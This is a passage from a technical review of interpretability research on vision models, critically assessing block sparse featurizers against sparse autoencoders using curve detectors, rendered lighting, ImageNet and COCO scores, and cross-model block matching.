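Interpretability researchers also debate whether one dictionary can contain both animals and their attributes. The debate starts from an imaginary network that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace. Each dimension is an attribute, such as furriness, size or tail length, and each animal is a particular combination of these attributes. Later parts of the network use both the animals and the attributes, so both seem to belong in the dictionary.

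A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let the first coordinate be furriness and the second ear length, and let a typical rabbit be the activation (0.8, 0.6). Measured along the rabbit direction, the activation has a value of 1, and the two attributes have values of 0.8 and 0.6. If a dictionary used all three features at these values, the reconstruction would be

$$1 \times (0.8,\, 0.6) + 0.8 \times (1,\, 0) + 0.6 \times (0,\, 1) = (1.6,\, 1.2)$$

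which counts the rabbit twice. Halving every value fixes the reconstruction, but then no feature has the value that the network actually uses. A computation that depends only on "rabbit" would appear to get half its input from the rabbit feature and half from furriness and ear length. With a thousand animals and fifty attributes, a diagram of the network's computations would be full of such connections.

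Critics replied that this network doesn't have a real concept of a rabbit. If a rabbit is only its usual attributes, the network can't represent a hairless one. Setting furriness to zero leaves (0, 0.6), and the value along the rabbit direction falls from 1 to 0.36. To recognize a rabbit whatever its attributes, the network would need a separate direction for the label "rabbit". The label and the attributes could then be added without counting anything twice, and an ordinary dictionary could contain them all.

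The defence was that the example deliberately has no separate labels. It is meant to show that a network could use features that don't form a dictionary, and a network with extra directions for labels is a different network. Another participant suggested describing each input with the features that give the shortest description. An ordinary rabbit would then need only "rabbit", and an unusually cute one would need "rabbit" plus "cute".

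Whether DINOv3 has a separate label for rabbits or only a combination of attributes is an empirical question. Photographs of hairless or short-eared rabbits would help answer it, because a separate label should keep its value on them and a combination of attributes should not.

In principle, a block could avoid the double counting if it contained the whole subspace. It would reconstruct the activation once, and a researcher could then measure "rabbit" and "furry" as different directions within that subspace. But in the imaginary network the subspace has fifty dimensions, so a BSF with b = 3 would need at least 17 blocks to cover it.

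## Tests with images whose content is controlled

Photographs of hairless rabbits are rare, and they differ from other rabbit photographs in lighting, pose and background. With drawn or rendered images, a researcher can change one property and hold the rest fixed. Researchers have used such images to study blocks for curves in InceptionV1, for lighting in DINOv3, and for a few simple attributes such as colour and shape.

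### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to arcs at one orientation, and its response fades as the arc rotates away from that orientation. An arc looks the same again only after a full 360° turn, because half a turn makes an arc that opens upward open downward.

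Cammarata and colleagues tested these neurons on drawings of arcs with different orientations and radii and nothing else in the picture. Photographs alone had left some doubt about what the neurons detect, because many of the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The neurons responded to the arcs, in some cases at 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour made little difference.

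The drawings also showed that at some orientations, none of the ten neurons responded much. Nobody could have learned this from the photographs that excite each neuron most.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained an SAE on part of the same layer and tested its atoms on the same kind of drawn arcs. Some atoms matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons. One neuron responded to two very different orientations. The SAE largely split it into one atom for each, although a third atom still responded to both. Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples, not a systematic count.

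### One block for every orientation

By 2024, the known curve detectors covered the full range of orientations much more completely, but each neuron or atom covered only part of it. Fel and colleagues tested whether a single block of a BSF would represent the whole range. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with b = 16 and recorded how its blocks responded as a drawn arc rotated through 360°. One block was active at every orientation, whereas each neuron or SAE atom responded only to a narrow range. They conclude that the neurons and atoms give a fragmented view of a single manifold.

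This is the clearest example of tiling in an image model, and of a block that avoids it. However, the block's coverage is less surprising given its size. Its sixteen dimensions are enough to give each of the ten original neurons its own axis, and a block that merely bundled ten separate detectors would also be active at every orientation. Grouping the detectors without labels would still be an achievement, but it wouldn't show that the network represents orientation as one continuous variable.

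The comparison with a single SAE atom is also uneven, because sixteen atoms together could cover the circle too. Fel and colleagues don't report whether other blocks respond to curves, so the study doesn't rule out block splitting.

### Loops that wind once, twice or three times

The more informative result concerns the path that the block's contribution takes through its subspace. As the arc's orientation θ goes from 0° to 360°, the contribution m(θ) traces a closed loop. Fourier analysis writes this loop as a sum of simpler ones, called harmonics:

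$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(p_\omega \cos \omega\theta + q_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

Here m̄ is the average contribution, and p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors that span a plane. In that plane, harmonic ω traces its loop ω times while the arc turns once.

Suppose that each loop is a circle. The table gives the position on each circle, measured as an angle from its starting point.

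| Orientation of the arc | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 60° | 60° | 120° | 180° |
| 120° | 120° | 240° | 0° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 240° | 240° | 120° | 0° |
| 300° | 300° | 240° | 180° |

On the first circle, every orientation has its own position. On the second, orientations 180° apart share a position, so this harmonic alone can't distinguish an arc from its upside-down version. On the third, orientations 120° apart share a position.

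Fel and colleagues found that the first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's contribution. The fourth accounts for 7%, so there is no clear break after the third.

A curve detector with only the first harmonic would fit in a two-dimensional block, but this loop needs eight dimensions for its first four harmonics. Most of the DINOv3 experiments use three-dimensional blocks (b = 3). If the two directions of each harmonic carry equal variance, the best three-dimensional subspace would hold all of the first harmonic and half of the second, or 68% of the variance. A BSF with blocks this small would probably spread curve orientation over several of them, so the number of blocks that represent curves may depend on the researcher's choice of b.

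### What the null test rules out

Any closed loop is a sum of harmonics, so finding some power in the second and third is not evidence of anything by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a null test, which shows what the analysis would produce if the network encoded only the first harmonic:

1. They recorded the network's response to the arc at 1,800 orientations.
2. They kept the first harmonic and replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, drawn independently at each orientation.
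3. They passed the result through the same block and repeated the Fourier analysis.

The table shows each harmonic's share of the variance. Its last row is a separate calculation, explained below.

| | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Null: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
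| Bell-shaped tuning, 20° wide | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

Noise can't explain the measured second and third harmonics, which are 470 and 314 times larger than under the null. The noise spreads over about 900 harmonics, so each one contains very little of it.

The block cannot have created the higher harmonics either. Because it is active at every orientation, its output is a linear function of its input, and a linear function of cos θ and sin θ contains no higher harmonics. They must come from the network, where the second and third harmonics are stronger than in the block.

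However, the null doesn't test a much simpler explanation, which is that the response is merely smooth. Noise that is independent at each orientation changes abruptly every fifth of a degree, while a network's response to a slowly turning arc is mostly smooth. Almost any smooth response that isn't a pure first harmonic would easily beat this null.

A neuron that responds only near one orientation must have higher harmonics. The function cos θ has a very broad peak, with values of 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°. Adding ¼ cos 2θ changes these values to 1.25, −0.25 and −0.75. The second harmonic narrows the peak without creating a second one at 180°.

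De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out the size of this effect for populations of neurons in the brain. Suppose that the neurons have identical bell-shaped tuning curves, evenly spaced around a circle. If σ is the standard deviation of each curve as a fraction of the full circle, the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to

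$$e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

Narrower tuning reduces σ and shifts variance into the higher harmonics. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* reports the same relation between narrow tuning and extra dimensions in a trained recurrent network that tracks head direction.

The last row of the table uses this formula with a standard deviation of 20°, chosen to fit the network's response. It gives 43%, 30%, 16% and 7%, compared with the measured 44%, 26%, 17% and 7%. This width is plausible because it makes a neuron's response fall to 8% of its peak at 45° from its preferred orientation, and Cammarata and colleagues found that arcs about that far away often produced activations near zero.

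The harmonics are real, but they may only describe ordinary bell-shaped tuning. In their plain-language account, Fel and colleagues call them learned symmetries that nobody had documented before. Showing that they are more than bell-shaped tuning would require a different null, such as an artificial population of evenly spaced, bell-shaped curve detectors with no other structure. Evidence that a later layer uses the second harmonic separately from the first would be even better.

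### Neurons that repeat after half a turn

An older puzzle is why some neurons in InceptionV1 respond the same way when their preferred pattern is rotated by 180°. Fel and colleagues suggest that these neurons read off the second harmonic of the curve manifold.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, had already explained this more directly by pointing out that some patterns, such as a straight line, look the same after half a turn, while an arc doesn't. They therefore describe the curve detectors as ten rotated copies that cover all 360 degrees.

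A later experiment with rotated photographs supports this distinction. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, showed the network each photograph at 16 rotations, plus a mirror image of each. The featurizer had to predict the activations for all 32 versions from the original alone, so each feature had 32 decoder vectors, one per version. The vectors for a curve feature matched again only after a 360° rotation, while those for a line feature also matched after 180°.

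Some curve detectors have a weak second response on the opposite side of the circle. Cammarata and colleagues found these "echoes" in two earlier layers, but not among the ten neurons they mainly studied. An echo at 180° strengthens the second harmonic, so the two descriptions are compatible. But the harmonic seems unlikely to cause the echoes. In the visual cortex, the tuning curves of single neurons jointly determine the shape of the ring that the population's activity traces out, according to *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*. The same applies to InceptionV1, because the block's coordinates are weighted sums of the activations of neurons in its layer. Neurons in later layers could use the second harmonic, but nobody has tested whether they do.

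### Sunlight on twelve models

For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues controlled a property of the whole scene, the position of the sun. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, in the graphics program Blender. For each model, they varied the sun's azimuth (its direction along the horizon) and its elevation (its angle above the horizon, from 15° to 90°). They ranked the blocks of a trained Grassmannian BSF by how closely each block's contribution varied with these angles across all twelve models.

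One of the two blocks that stood out follows luminance, the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and the other follows the amount of cast shadow in the image. Both are active on every model. As the sun moves round, the norm of the luminance block rises and falls with the true luminance at every elevation. Fel and colleagues plot this match but don't report a correlation or an error.

The BSF learned these blocks without any information about lighting, but Fel and colleagues used the known sun positions to choose them. The best of thousands of blocks was bound to look fairly good. Its consistency across objects is also partly due to the ranking, which favored blocks that varied with the light on all twelve. A close match on so many shapes and sun positions is still unlikely to be luck. Choosing the blocks on six objects and testing them on the other six would have measured how much the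 selection helped.

It is also unclear whether the first block represents sunlight or just brightness, because the two rise and fall together when the sun moves over an unchanging surface. Rendering the same teapot in black and in white would distinguish them, since a block for sunlight should respond similarly to both. The shadow block might likewise respond to dark surfaces as well as shadows.

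Despite this doubt, the result helps show how the representation of a rabbit is divided among blocks. The bunny activates the same two blocks as the cow and the teapot, so part of what DINOv3 encodes about the bunny is captured by blocks that are not specific to rabbits. The examples inspected earlier left open whether such shared attributes get their own blocks. Here at least one attribute does, whether it is light or brightness.

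### Would an SAE have split the lighting?

Fel and colleagues write that an SAE would fragment lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity. They don't report running an SAE on these renders, so this is a prediction from theory. They had already trained versions with b = 1 on DINOv3 for other comparisons, so the test would have needed little extra work.

There are reasons to doubt the prediction. Luminance is a single quantity that goes up and down, so one direction can represent it. The SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on artificial data also stopped tiling when features varied in strength, as lighting does. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which used an SAE, had already reported traces of lighting and shadow concepts in DINOv2's register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch.

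The published curves don't show that the luminance block needs more than one dimension either. Its norm follows luminance, and Fel and colleagues say that its coordinates order the degree of illumination, which is much the same information. Better evidence of a manifold would be a block whose norm gave the strength of the light and whose coordinates gave the sun's direction, since an SAE atom could represent the strength but not the direction.

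### Colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested a wider range of properties, though they describe the work in a single sentence. They trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, settling on three-dimensional blocks with 64 active at once. They rendered artificial images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape, and found dedicated blocks for each property.

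They give no scores, and "dedicated" could mean several things. A block might respond only to colour, or it might respond most to colour but also to shape. Several blocks might share one property, as happened with most of the features they examined in these networks. They promise more detail in a follow-up paper on comparing models, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Position would be especially useful to vary. If a BSF has separate blocks for a patch's position in the image, the arch block is less likely to be actually encoding height. Rendering an arch at several heights, and then upside down, would directly test whether it is.

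### Choosing what to vary

In chosen photographs, several properties vary together, and there is no independent measurement to compare a block with. The renderer supplied the true luminance of every image, so a mismatch would have been visible, but nobody has a true value for where a patch lies between cabbage and cauliflower.

Tests with controlled images cover only the properties someone thought to vary. Fel and colleagues varied the orientation of their arcs, so their Fourier analysis doesn't show how the block responds to radius. They predict that deeper layers encode an arc's curvature together with its position on an object, as area V4 of the visual cortex does. Drawings could test this prediction too.

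Artificial images can also push a network outside its normal range. A response 24 standard deviations above average is far beyond what most photographs produce, and a block may behave differently at that level. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes in an arc's orientation or radius could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. A block that appears to vary smoothly when the sun moves in large steps might vary less smoothly between those steps.

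An obvious experiment would be to render a rabbit and change its ear length, fur colour and head angle one at a time. Counting the blocks that respond to each change would show how the BSF divides those properties. Repeating the changes on a fox would show which blocks are specific to rabbits. Fel and colleagues could have used their bunny for this, but they changed only the light.

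## Scores for semantic coherence

Researchers have scored blocks using labelled photographs, which cover many more concepts than drawings and renders do, and using reviewers, who can judge even blocks that match no label. Researchers have always done this scoring after training, so they can use the scores to find blocks that help reconstruction but have no clear meaning.

### One block for each ImageNet class

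Fel and colleagues measured how well a single block can detect each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the class) with recall (the share of the class's images that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For every pairing of a class with a block, they followed four steps:

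1. Take the patches on which the block is active, and label each with the class of its image.
2. Use logistic regression to find the direction v inside the block's subspace that best separates the class's patches from the others.
3. Score each image by the largest value of z_g · v over its 196 patches.
4. Choose the threshold that gives the highest F1.

They then kept the best block for each class. They made these choices on 200,000 training images, or about 200 per class.

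The SAE in this comparison was a Vanilla BSF with b = 1. In dictionaries of 32,768 blocks, larger blocks scored higher than the SAE at every value of k, and the gap widened as b increased. Fel and colleagues see this as a sign that blocks represent finer, more class-selective concepts than single directions do.

The comparison favours blocks, though. Step 2 uses labels to choose a direction inside each block, but an atom has only one direction, so the SAE's score uses its code as it is. Suppose a block gives cabbages the code (1, 0) and cauliflowers the code (0, 1), and the two are equally common. Both codes have norm 1, so a cabbage detector that used the norm would have recall 1, precision 1/2 and F1 0.67. With labels, logistic regression can find the direction (1, −1)/√2, along which cabbages have a positive projection and cauliflowers a negative one, and F1 rises to 1 even though the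 block is the same. A high score therefore shows that a block contains the information needed to detect a class, which is weaker than showing that the block stands for that class.

Overfitting is probably a minor problem, since a direction in a four-dimensional block has only three free parameters and there are about 200 images per class. The difference in dictionary size matters more. With the same G and k, a dictionary with b = 4 has 131,072 directions, compared with 32,768 for b = 1, and four times as many active coefficients. This extra freedom alone could make the gap widen with b.

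The test would be fairer if it scored blocks by their norm alone, or if it let the SAE combine its four best atoms with weights fitted to the labels. Fel and colleagues report neither variant. Scores for random subspaces would also help, as a floor. They did include a floor, based on random directions, in a related test that measured how much of a direction learned from raw activations lies inside its best-matching block.

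### Smoother maps

A block that follows an ear or a shadow should be active on neighbouring patches. Fel and colleagues therefore measured how abruptly each feature's activation changes across an image. They made a 14-by-14 map of the block norm (or the absolute value of the code, for an SAE), kept the eight strongest features in each image, and rescaled each map so that its squared values sum to one. Writing a_p for the value at patch p, they computed two measures over all pairs of adjacent patches:

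$$\text{total variation} = \sum_{p \sim q} |a_p - a_q|, \qquad \text{Dirichlet energy} = \sum_{p \sim q} (a_p - a_q)^2$$

A lower total variation means a smoother map. For example, suppose a feature is equally active on four patches, so each has the value 1/2. If the patches form a square away from the image's edge, eight pairs of neighbours differ, giving a total variation of 4. If the patches are scattered, 16 pairs differ, giving a total variation of 8.

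Blocks had smoother maps than atoms at every k. With 64 active features, the maps were roughly five times smoother at b = 4 than at b = 1. DINOv3's own smoothness can't explain this gap, because both featurizers used the same activations.

Less tiling would produce this result. If the code for an ear moves around a circle from the ear's base to its tip, the norm stays constant while the absolute value of each coordinate rises and falls. A block's map would therefore cover the whole ear evenly, while an atom's map would cover only part of it.

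Merging unrelated concepts would also make maps smoother. A block that combined rabbits with grass might be active across a whole photograph, and a map with the same value everywhere has a total variation of zero. Keeping the eight strongest features in each image probably favours such broad features too. Randomly grouping an SAE's atoms into fours and measuring the smoothness of each group's norm would show how much of the improvement comes from pooling alone, but Fel and colleagues don't report this control.

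### Reading all the codes at once

Fel and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are linear models that predict a label from frozen features. The probes used every block's code to predict ImageNet classes, the object at each patch in ADE20K, and the depth of each patch in NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on DINOv3's raw activations.

The codes performed better than the raw activations on classification and came close to matching them on segmentation and depth. Results on all three tasks improved as k increased.

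A code can't contain more information than the activation it comes from, so its advantage in classification must come from how it arranges that information. One likely reason is pooling. To classify an image, Fel and colleagues kept each code entry's largest absolute value across all patches. When an entry is nearly always zero, this value records whether the feature appeared anywhere in the image. Raw coordinates mix many concepts, so pooling works badly for them. Raw activations did better on segmentation and depth, which need no pooling across patches.

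These probes measure how much useful information the featurizer keeps. They are weak evidence that individual blocks are coherent, because a probe with access to the whole code can combine partial information from hundreds of blocks.

### Reviewing every block

Chang and Krutsylo had reviewers look at what each block responds to, so that they could judge even blocks that don't match a labelled class. They had every block in their dictionaries reviewed, which avoided the selection problem that affects galleries of examples.

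They trained their featurizers on DINOv3's last-layer activations for 2,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined everyday objects. Each dictionary had 75 blocks of 12 directions, with 32 active on each patch. They repeated the training seven times, changing the order of the data but not the images or the initialization.

For each block, Chang and Krutsylo picked the six images, out of 1,500 new ones, whose patches produced the strongest responses. They marked those patches and divided the images into three fixed pairs. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged every case in three separate sessions without knowing which method had produced the block. For each pair, it decided whether the marked regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object, a part or a material. Generic edges or a very broad category did not count. In another review, it decided whether a single theme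 fitted at least five of the six images. The majority verdict from the three sessions decided each case.

| Featurizer | Object labels in training | Pairs with a shared specific meaning | Pairs with a shared visual structure | Blocks with one theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | No | 59.9% | 54.7% | 66.1% |
| Vanilla BSF with object losses | Yes | 67.9% | 62.9% | 70.7% |
| SLiCS | Yes | 83.4% | 80.4% | 97.1% |
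| Guided Group Featurizer (GGF) | Yes | 93.4% | 86.0% | 99.4% |

SLiCS, an earlier supervised method, learns a separate small dictionary for each labelled category and allows only non-negative codes. Chang and Krutsylo adapted it from whole images to patches. They chose the number of blocks to match its 75 dictionaries, one for each COCO category they used.

Of the 525 blocks trained without labels across the seven runs, 347 (about two thirds) had a clear theme, and another 166 had a theme that fitted three or four of the six images. Only 11 had no theme that fitted more than two. The partial cases may be blocks that hold two or more concepts, like those that Jerpelea and Ananthram found on synthetic data.

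### What the 60% figure can support

The reviews used very different dictionaries from those of Fel and colleagues. When 32 of 75 blocks must be active on every patch, the average block is active on 43% of patches. With 32 active blocks out of 32,768, the figure is 0.1%. A block that is active on almost half of all patches is very unlikely to be specific to a concept such as baseball gloves, so the small dictionary probably lowered the unguided score. The training set was also small, with 392,000 patches compared with about 250 million in all of ImageNet-1k. A large dictionary might score better, but it would also contain many rarely used blocks, and nobody has reviewed a random sample of those.

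Chang and Krutsylo also did not have the reviewer judge random subspaces or DINOv3's own coordinates, so it's unclear how far above chance 60% is. The high scores for guided blocks at least show that the reviewer was willing to call a block coherent.

Three sessions with one AI model may share the same mistakes, so they don't count as three independent reviewers. Chang and Krutsylo repeated the reviews with a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave lower scores overall but also ranked GGF first on every measure. They acknowledge that human validation is still missing.

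The reviewer also saw only each block's strongest responses, so the scores test whether a large norm has a consistent meaning, but not whether nearby positions in the subspace correspond to similar content. That correspondence is the main reason for using subspaces instead of directions.

These reviews didn't include an ordinary SAE, so they can't show that blocks are more coherent than atoms. Chang and Krutsylo compared GGF with Concept-SAE in other tests, but Concept-SAE learns from labels about which concepts are present and where. The F1 test included an ordinary SAE but gave the blocks an advantage.

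### How object guidance works

GGF differs from the Vanilla BSF only in its training. For each object category, Chang and Krutsylo compute the 12 directions that account for most of the squared length of the patches it covers, and use them as the starting directions of one block. In larger dictionaries, the remaining blocks start at random.

Chang and Krutsylo then train the featurizer on reconstruction alone for 7,640 updates. Next, they choose the blocks that best represent each category on the training images and train for another 3,000 updates with two additional losses.

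One loss concerns what distinguishes an object from its surroundings. For each outlined object, they average the activations of its patches and subtract the average over patches in the same image that don't contain its category. Call this contrast δx, and let δr be the same difference computed from the chosen block's contribution alone. The loss is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta x - \delta r\rVert^2}{\lVert \delta x\rVert^2}$$

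which is zero when the block reproduces the whole contrast. The other loss rewards a block for having a larger norm on the object's patches than elsewhere. An automatic controller adjusts the weights of both losses during training. The finished featurizer needs no outlines.

Guidance makes reconstruction worse. With 4,096 blocks, GGF explained 76.9% of the variance in the activations, compared with 80.4% for the Vanilla BSF. None of these guided models met the limit on reconstruction error that Chang and Krutsylo originally set.

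They also trained versions with only some of the changes. Starting the blocks from object patches raised the average precision of locating objects by block norm from 51.7% to 68.6%, but raised the share of the contrast that one block reproduced only from 21.4% to 23.6%. Adding the object losses raised that share to 42.3%. Reconstruction training seems to do little to keep an object in one block, even when the object starts there.

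### One object, several blocks

Chang and Krutsylo call the reproduced share of the contrast Capture:

$$\text{Capture} = 1 - \frac{\sum_o \lVert \delta x_o - \delta r_o\rVert^2}{\sum_o \lVert \delta x_o\rVert^2}$$

The scores sum over the objects in a category and then average over categories. With 4,096 blocks, the chosen unguided block captured 21.4% of an object's contrast, compared with 42.8% for the guided block. Guidance increased Capture in all 75 categories in every run. The guided score shows that one block can capture much more of an object than it usually does after unsupervised training, but it is not independent evidence of meaning, because the featurizer was trained on almost the same quantity.

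The unguided scores are more informative about how a concept is divided. COCO has no rabbit category, but it includes dogs, sheep and many other objects. Chang and Krutsylo added blocks one at a time from dictionaries of 1,024, choosing each by how much it improved Capture on training images.

| Featurizer | One block | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Vanilla BSF with object losses | 41.8% | 50.8% |
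| GGF | 42.5% | 52.1% |

It took about four unguided blocks to match one guided block. On VOC, another set of photographs with outlined objects, the best unguided block captured 19.6%, the best four captured 38.7%, and all the blocks together captured 79.8%. The best block thus captured about a quarter of what all the blocks did together, and the best four captured less than half.

This spread isn't necessarily a failure. Chang and Krutsylo describe objects as stand-ins for concepts, but the contrast between a dog and a lawn includes every difference between them, such as fur, colour, shape and lighting. A featurizer that gave fur and brown their own blocks would get a low Capture score for dogs, even if it had recovered DINOv3's concepts perfectly. Accidental block splitting would lower the score in the same way, so Capture can't distinguish between the two explanations.

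Unguided blocks also varied a lot between runs. For broccoli, the average precision of the chosen block had a mean of 58.5% and a standard deviation of 49.9 points over three runs, so one run must have been close to zero and the other two above 70%. In the failed run, either no block located broccoli or the block chosen after the initial training later stopped locating it. The guided block scored 89.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On synthetic data, too, some factors had their own block in only some runs.

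When an unguided block matched an object, it often still matched when the object's appearance changed. Chang and Krutsylo cut out objects from six categories, placed them on a plain background and varied their rotation, size and brightness. They tested how well each category's block ranked its own objects above those from the other five, and took the worst result over 15 conditions. These worst results averaged 75.8% for unguided blocks and 80.9% for guided ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Without guidance, the result was 92.8% for dogs but only 53.0% for chairs.

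### Categories left out of guidance

If guidance taught a featurizer to organize its blocks around objects in general, guidance should also help with objects for which the featurizer received no labels. Chang and Krutsylo tested this by dividing the 75 categories into two halves and training a featurizer with guidance on each half. Objects from the other half could still appear in the training photographs, but training did not use their outlines.

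They then looked for the block that best detected each left-out category. They set each block's threshold on 400 labelled images so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of images without the object, then tested the block on 1,500 other images.

| Featurizer | Images with the object that one block detects | Images without it that the block flags |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 57.2% | 5.2% |
| Vanilla BSF with object losses | 59.2% | 5.3% |
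| GGF | 66.1% | 5.1% |

The unguided result is quite good for a single block, since a block unrelated to the object would detect only about 5% of these images. But most objects are rare, so only 24% of the images that the unguided blocks flagged contained the object.

Guidance improved detection by nine points and raised capture from 8.5% to 20.3%, but it did not help the blocks locate the left-out objects. Average precision over patches was 22.9% with guidance and 22.4% without. Similarity between categories could explain these results. A block guided on cows, for example, would capture much of what distinguishes a sheep from a field and would respond to photographs of sheep. But it would be poor at finding sheep patches across the whole dataset, because it would rank cow patches just as highly.

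The reviews of these half-guided dictionaries also suggest that guidance mostly helps the blocks that receive it. If half the blocks were as coherent as guided blocks and the other half as coherent as unguided ones, 82.8% would have a single theme (the average of 99.4% and 66.1%), which matches the measured figure. For pairs with a shared specific meaning, the same calculation gives 76.7%, slightly below the measured 79.9%. These results can therefore be explained without the blocks that had no guidance of their own becoming much more coherent.

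### Guidance when the true factors are known

Chang and Krutsylo also rebuilt the synthetic test with 128 known factors, using 256 blocks of four directions and k = 4. In this test, the guided featurizer had stronger guidance than object outlines provide, because its training used each factor's exact contribution.

| Featurizer | Mean recovery R² |
|---|---|
| GGF | 0.98 |
| Vanilla BSF | 0.97 |
| Group Lasso BSF | 0.93 |
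| Grassmannian BSF | 0.87 |

With guidance, every factor scored above 0.90 in all three runs, which is unsurprising because the model was given the answers during training. The Vanilla BSF scored within two points of the guided model without the answers, a more impressive result that supports the high scores Fel and colleagues reported.

The Grassmannian result falls between the score of at least 0.93 that Fel and colleagues obtained and the 0.77 that Jerpelea and Ananthram obtained. Much of the shortfall comes from interference from the other factors, which limits even a perfect Grassmannian dictionary with blocks of this size to about 0.91. On photographs, this variant located objects slightly better than the other two but captured less of the objects' contrast. In dictionaries of 1,024 three-dimensional blocks, its chosen blocks captured 16.5% of the contrast on average, compared with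 20.9% for Vanilla and 21.2% for Group Lasso. Fel and colleagues used the Grassmannian variant for most of their DINOv3 examples, so another variant might have divided those concepts among fewer blocks.

Guidance made little difference on synthetic data but doubled Capture on photographs. This may be because the synthetic labels name the true factors, which unguided training already finds, while COCO's labels name whole objects, which DINOv3 may not represent as single factors. Photographs may also violate the featurizer's assumptions, causing training to split concepts it would otherwise have kept whole. Labels for parts and materials would help separate these explanations. If unguided blocks captured most of the contrast for "fur" or "wheel" but little for "dog" or "car", the featurizer would probably be splitting objects because DINOv3 represents them as several concepts.

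### Matching blocks between DINOv3 and CLIP

Agreement between networks can be checked without labels or reviewers. DINOv3 and CLIP were trained differently, so a concept that appears in both is less likely to be a quirk of one network or training run.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained separate BSFs on the two networks and paired blocks whose activations were correlated. They found a few hundred strong matches and report that blocks found in only one network were rare. Since each dictionary had thousands of blocks, most must have had only a partial counterpart. One would expect this if both networks represent similar concepts but the featurizers divide them differently. The partial matches could also reflect weak correlations between loosely related concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't give the thresholds they used.

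They also trained their block crosscoder on layer 10 of both DINOv3 and CLIP. They reserved 2,048 of its 8,192 blocks for DINOv3 and 2,048 for CLIP, and the two networks shared the other 4,096. They then checked whether the blocks of each separately trained BSF also appeared in the crosscoder.

| | DINOv3's blocks | CLIP's blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Of those found, matched to a shared block | 26% | 62% |
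| Of those found, matched to a block reserved for DINOv3 | 73% | 5% |
| Of those found, matched to a block reserved for CLIP | 1% | 33% |

The 82% is encouraging for DINOv3, because two different training procedures produced blocks that are active on similar inputs. The evidence that the networks share those blocks is much weaker. Multiplying the rates shows that only 21% of DINOv3's blocks and 33% of CLIP's matched a shared block.

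That fits poorly with the finding that private blocks are rare. The crosscoder may have used a reserved block whenever the block suited DINOv3 slightly better, even if CLIP had a similar concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINOv3's or are harder to recover.

Matching activations also does not compare the geometry inside the blocks. Two blocks could both respond to rabbit ears while one encodes position along the ear and the other encodes its colour. Predicting one block's coordinates from the other's, on patches where both are active, would test whether the networks share the whole subspace or whether their blocks are only active on the same patches.

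## Compression and the number of dimensions used

Training a BSF requires choosing the number of blocks G, the dimensions per block b and the number of active blocks k, and these choices affect how the BSF divides a concept. Fel and colleagues compared the options by how short a description of DINOv3's activations each resulting featurizer allows. This comparison requires no labels or known factors.

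### Why reconstruction cannot rank featurizers

R², the simplest possible criterion, is the share of the activations' variance that a featurizer reconstructs. Fel and colleagues found that it rises with G, k and b for all three BSF variants, as expected, because each increase gives the featurizer more freedom. A single block with b = 768 could reconstruct every DINOv3 activation perfectly by merely rewriting it in other coordinates.

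Blocks had the largest advantage over single directions in small dictionaries, and the gap narrowed as G grew. Fel and colleagues explain that a large dictionary can cover one factor with several small blocks. The number of blocks a concept is split across may therefore depend partly on how many are available.

### How accurate a reconstruction has to be

To test how much accuracy matters in practice, Fel and colleagues rounded every number in DINOv3's activations to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, using 13 settings of Δ from 0 to 7. With Δ = 1.5, for example, the values 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0 become 0, 1.5 and 1.5. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, this rounding adds an average squared error of about Δ²/12 = 0.19, so R² falls to about 0.81.

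They then gave the rounded activations to linear probes that they had trained on the original ones. Classification and segmentation performance hardly dropped until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy, measured as the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within 25% of the truth. These values serve as fidelity floors, below which a reconstruction loses information that the task uses.

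A featurizer's errors may lower probe accuracy more than rounding errors do at the same R². Rounding spreads its errors over all the coordinates, and a linear probe largely averages them out. A featurizer drops whatever falls outside its k selected blocks, so it could lose the same faint or rare concept every time. Running the probes on BSF reconstructions would test this, but the published probes use either rounded activations or the BSF's codes.

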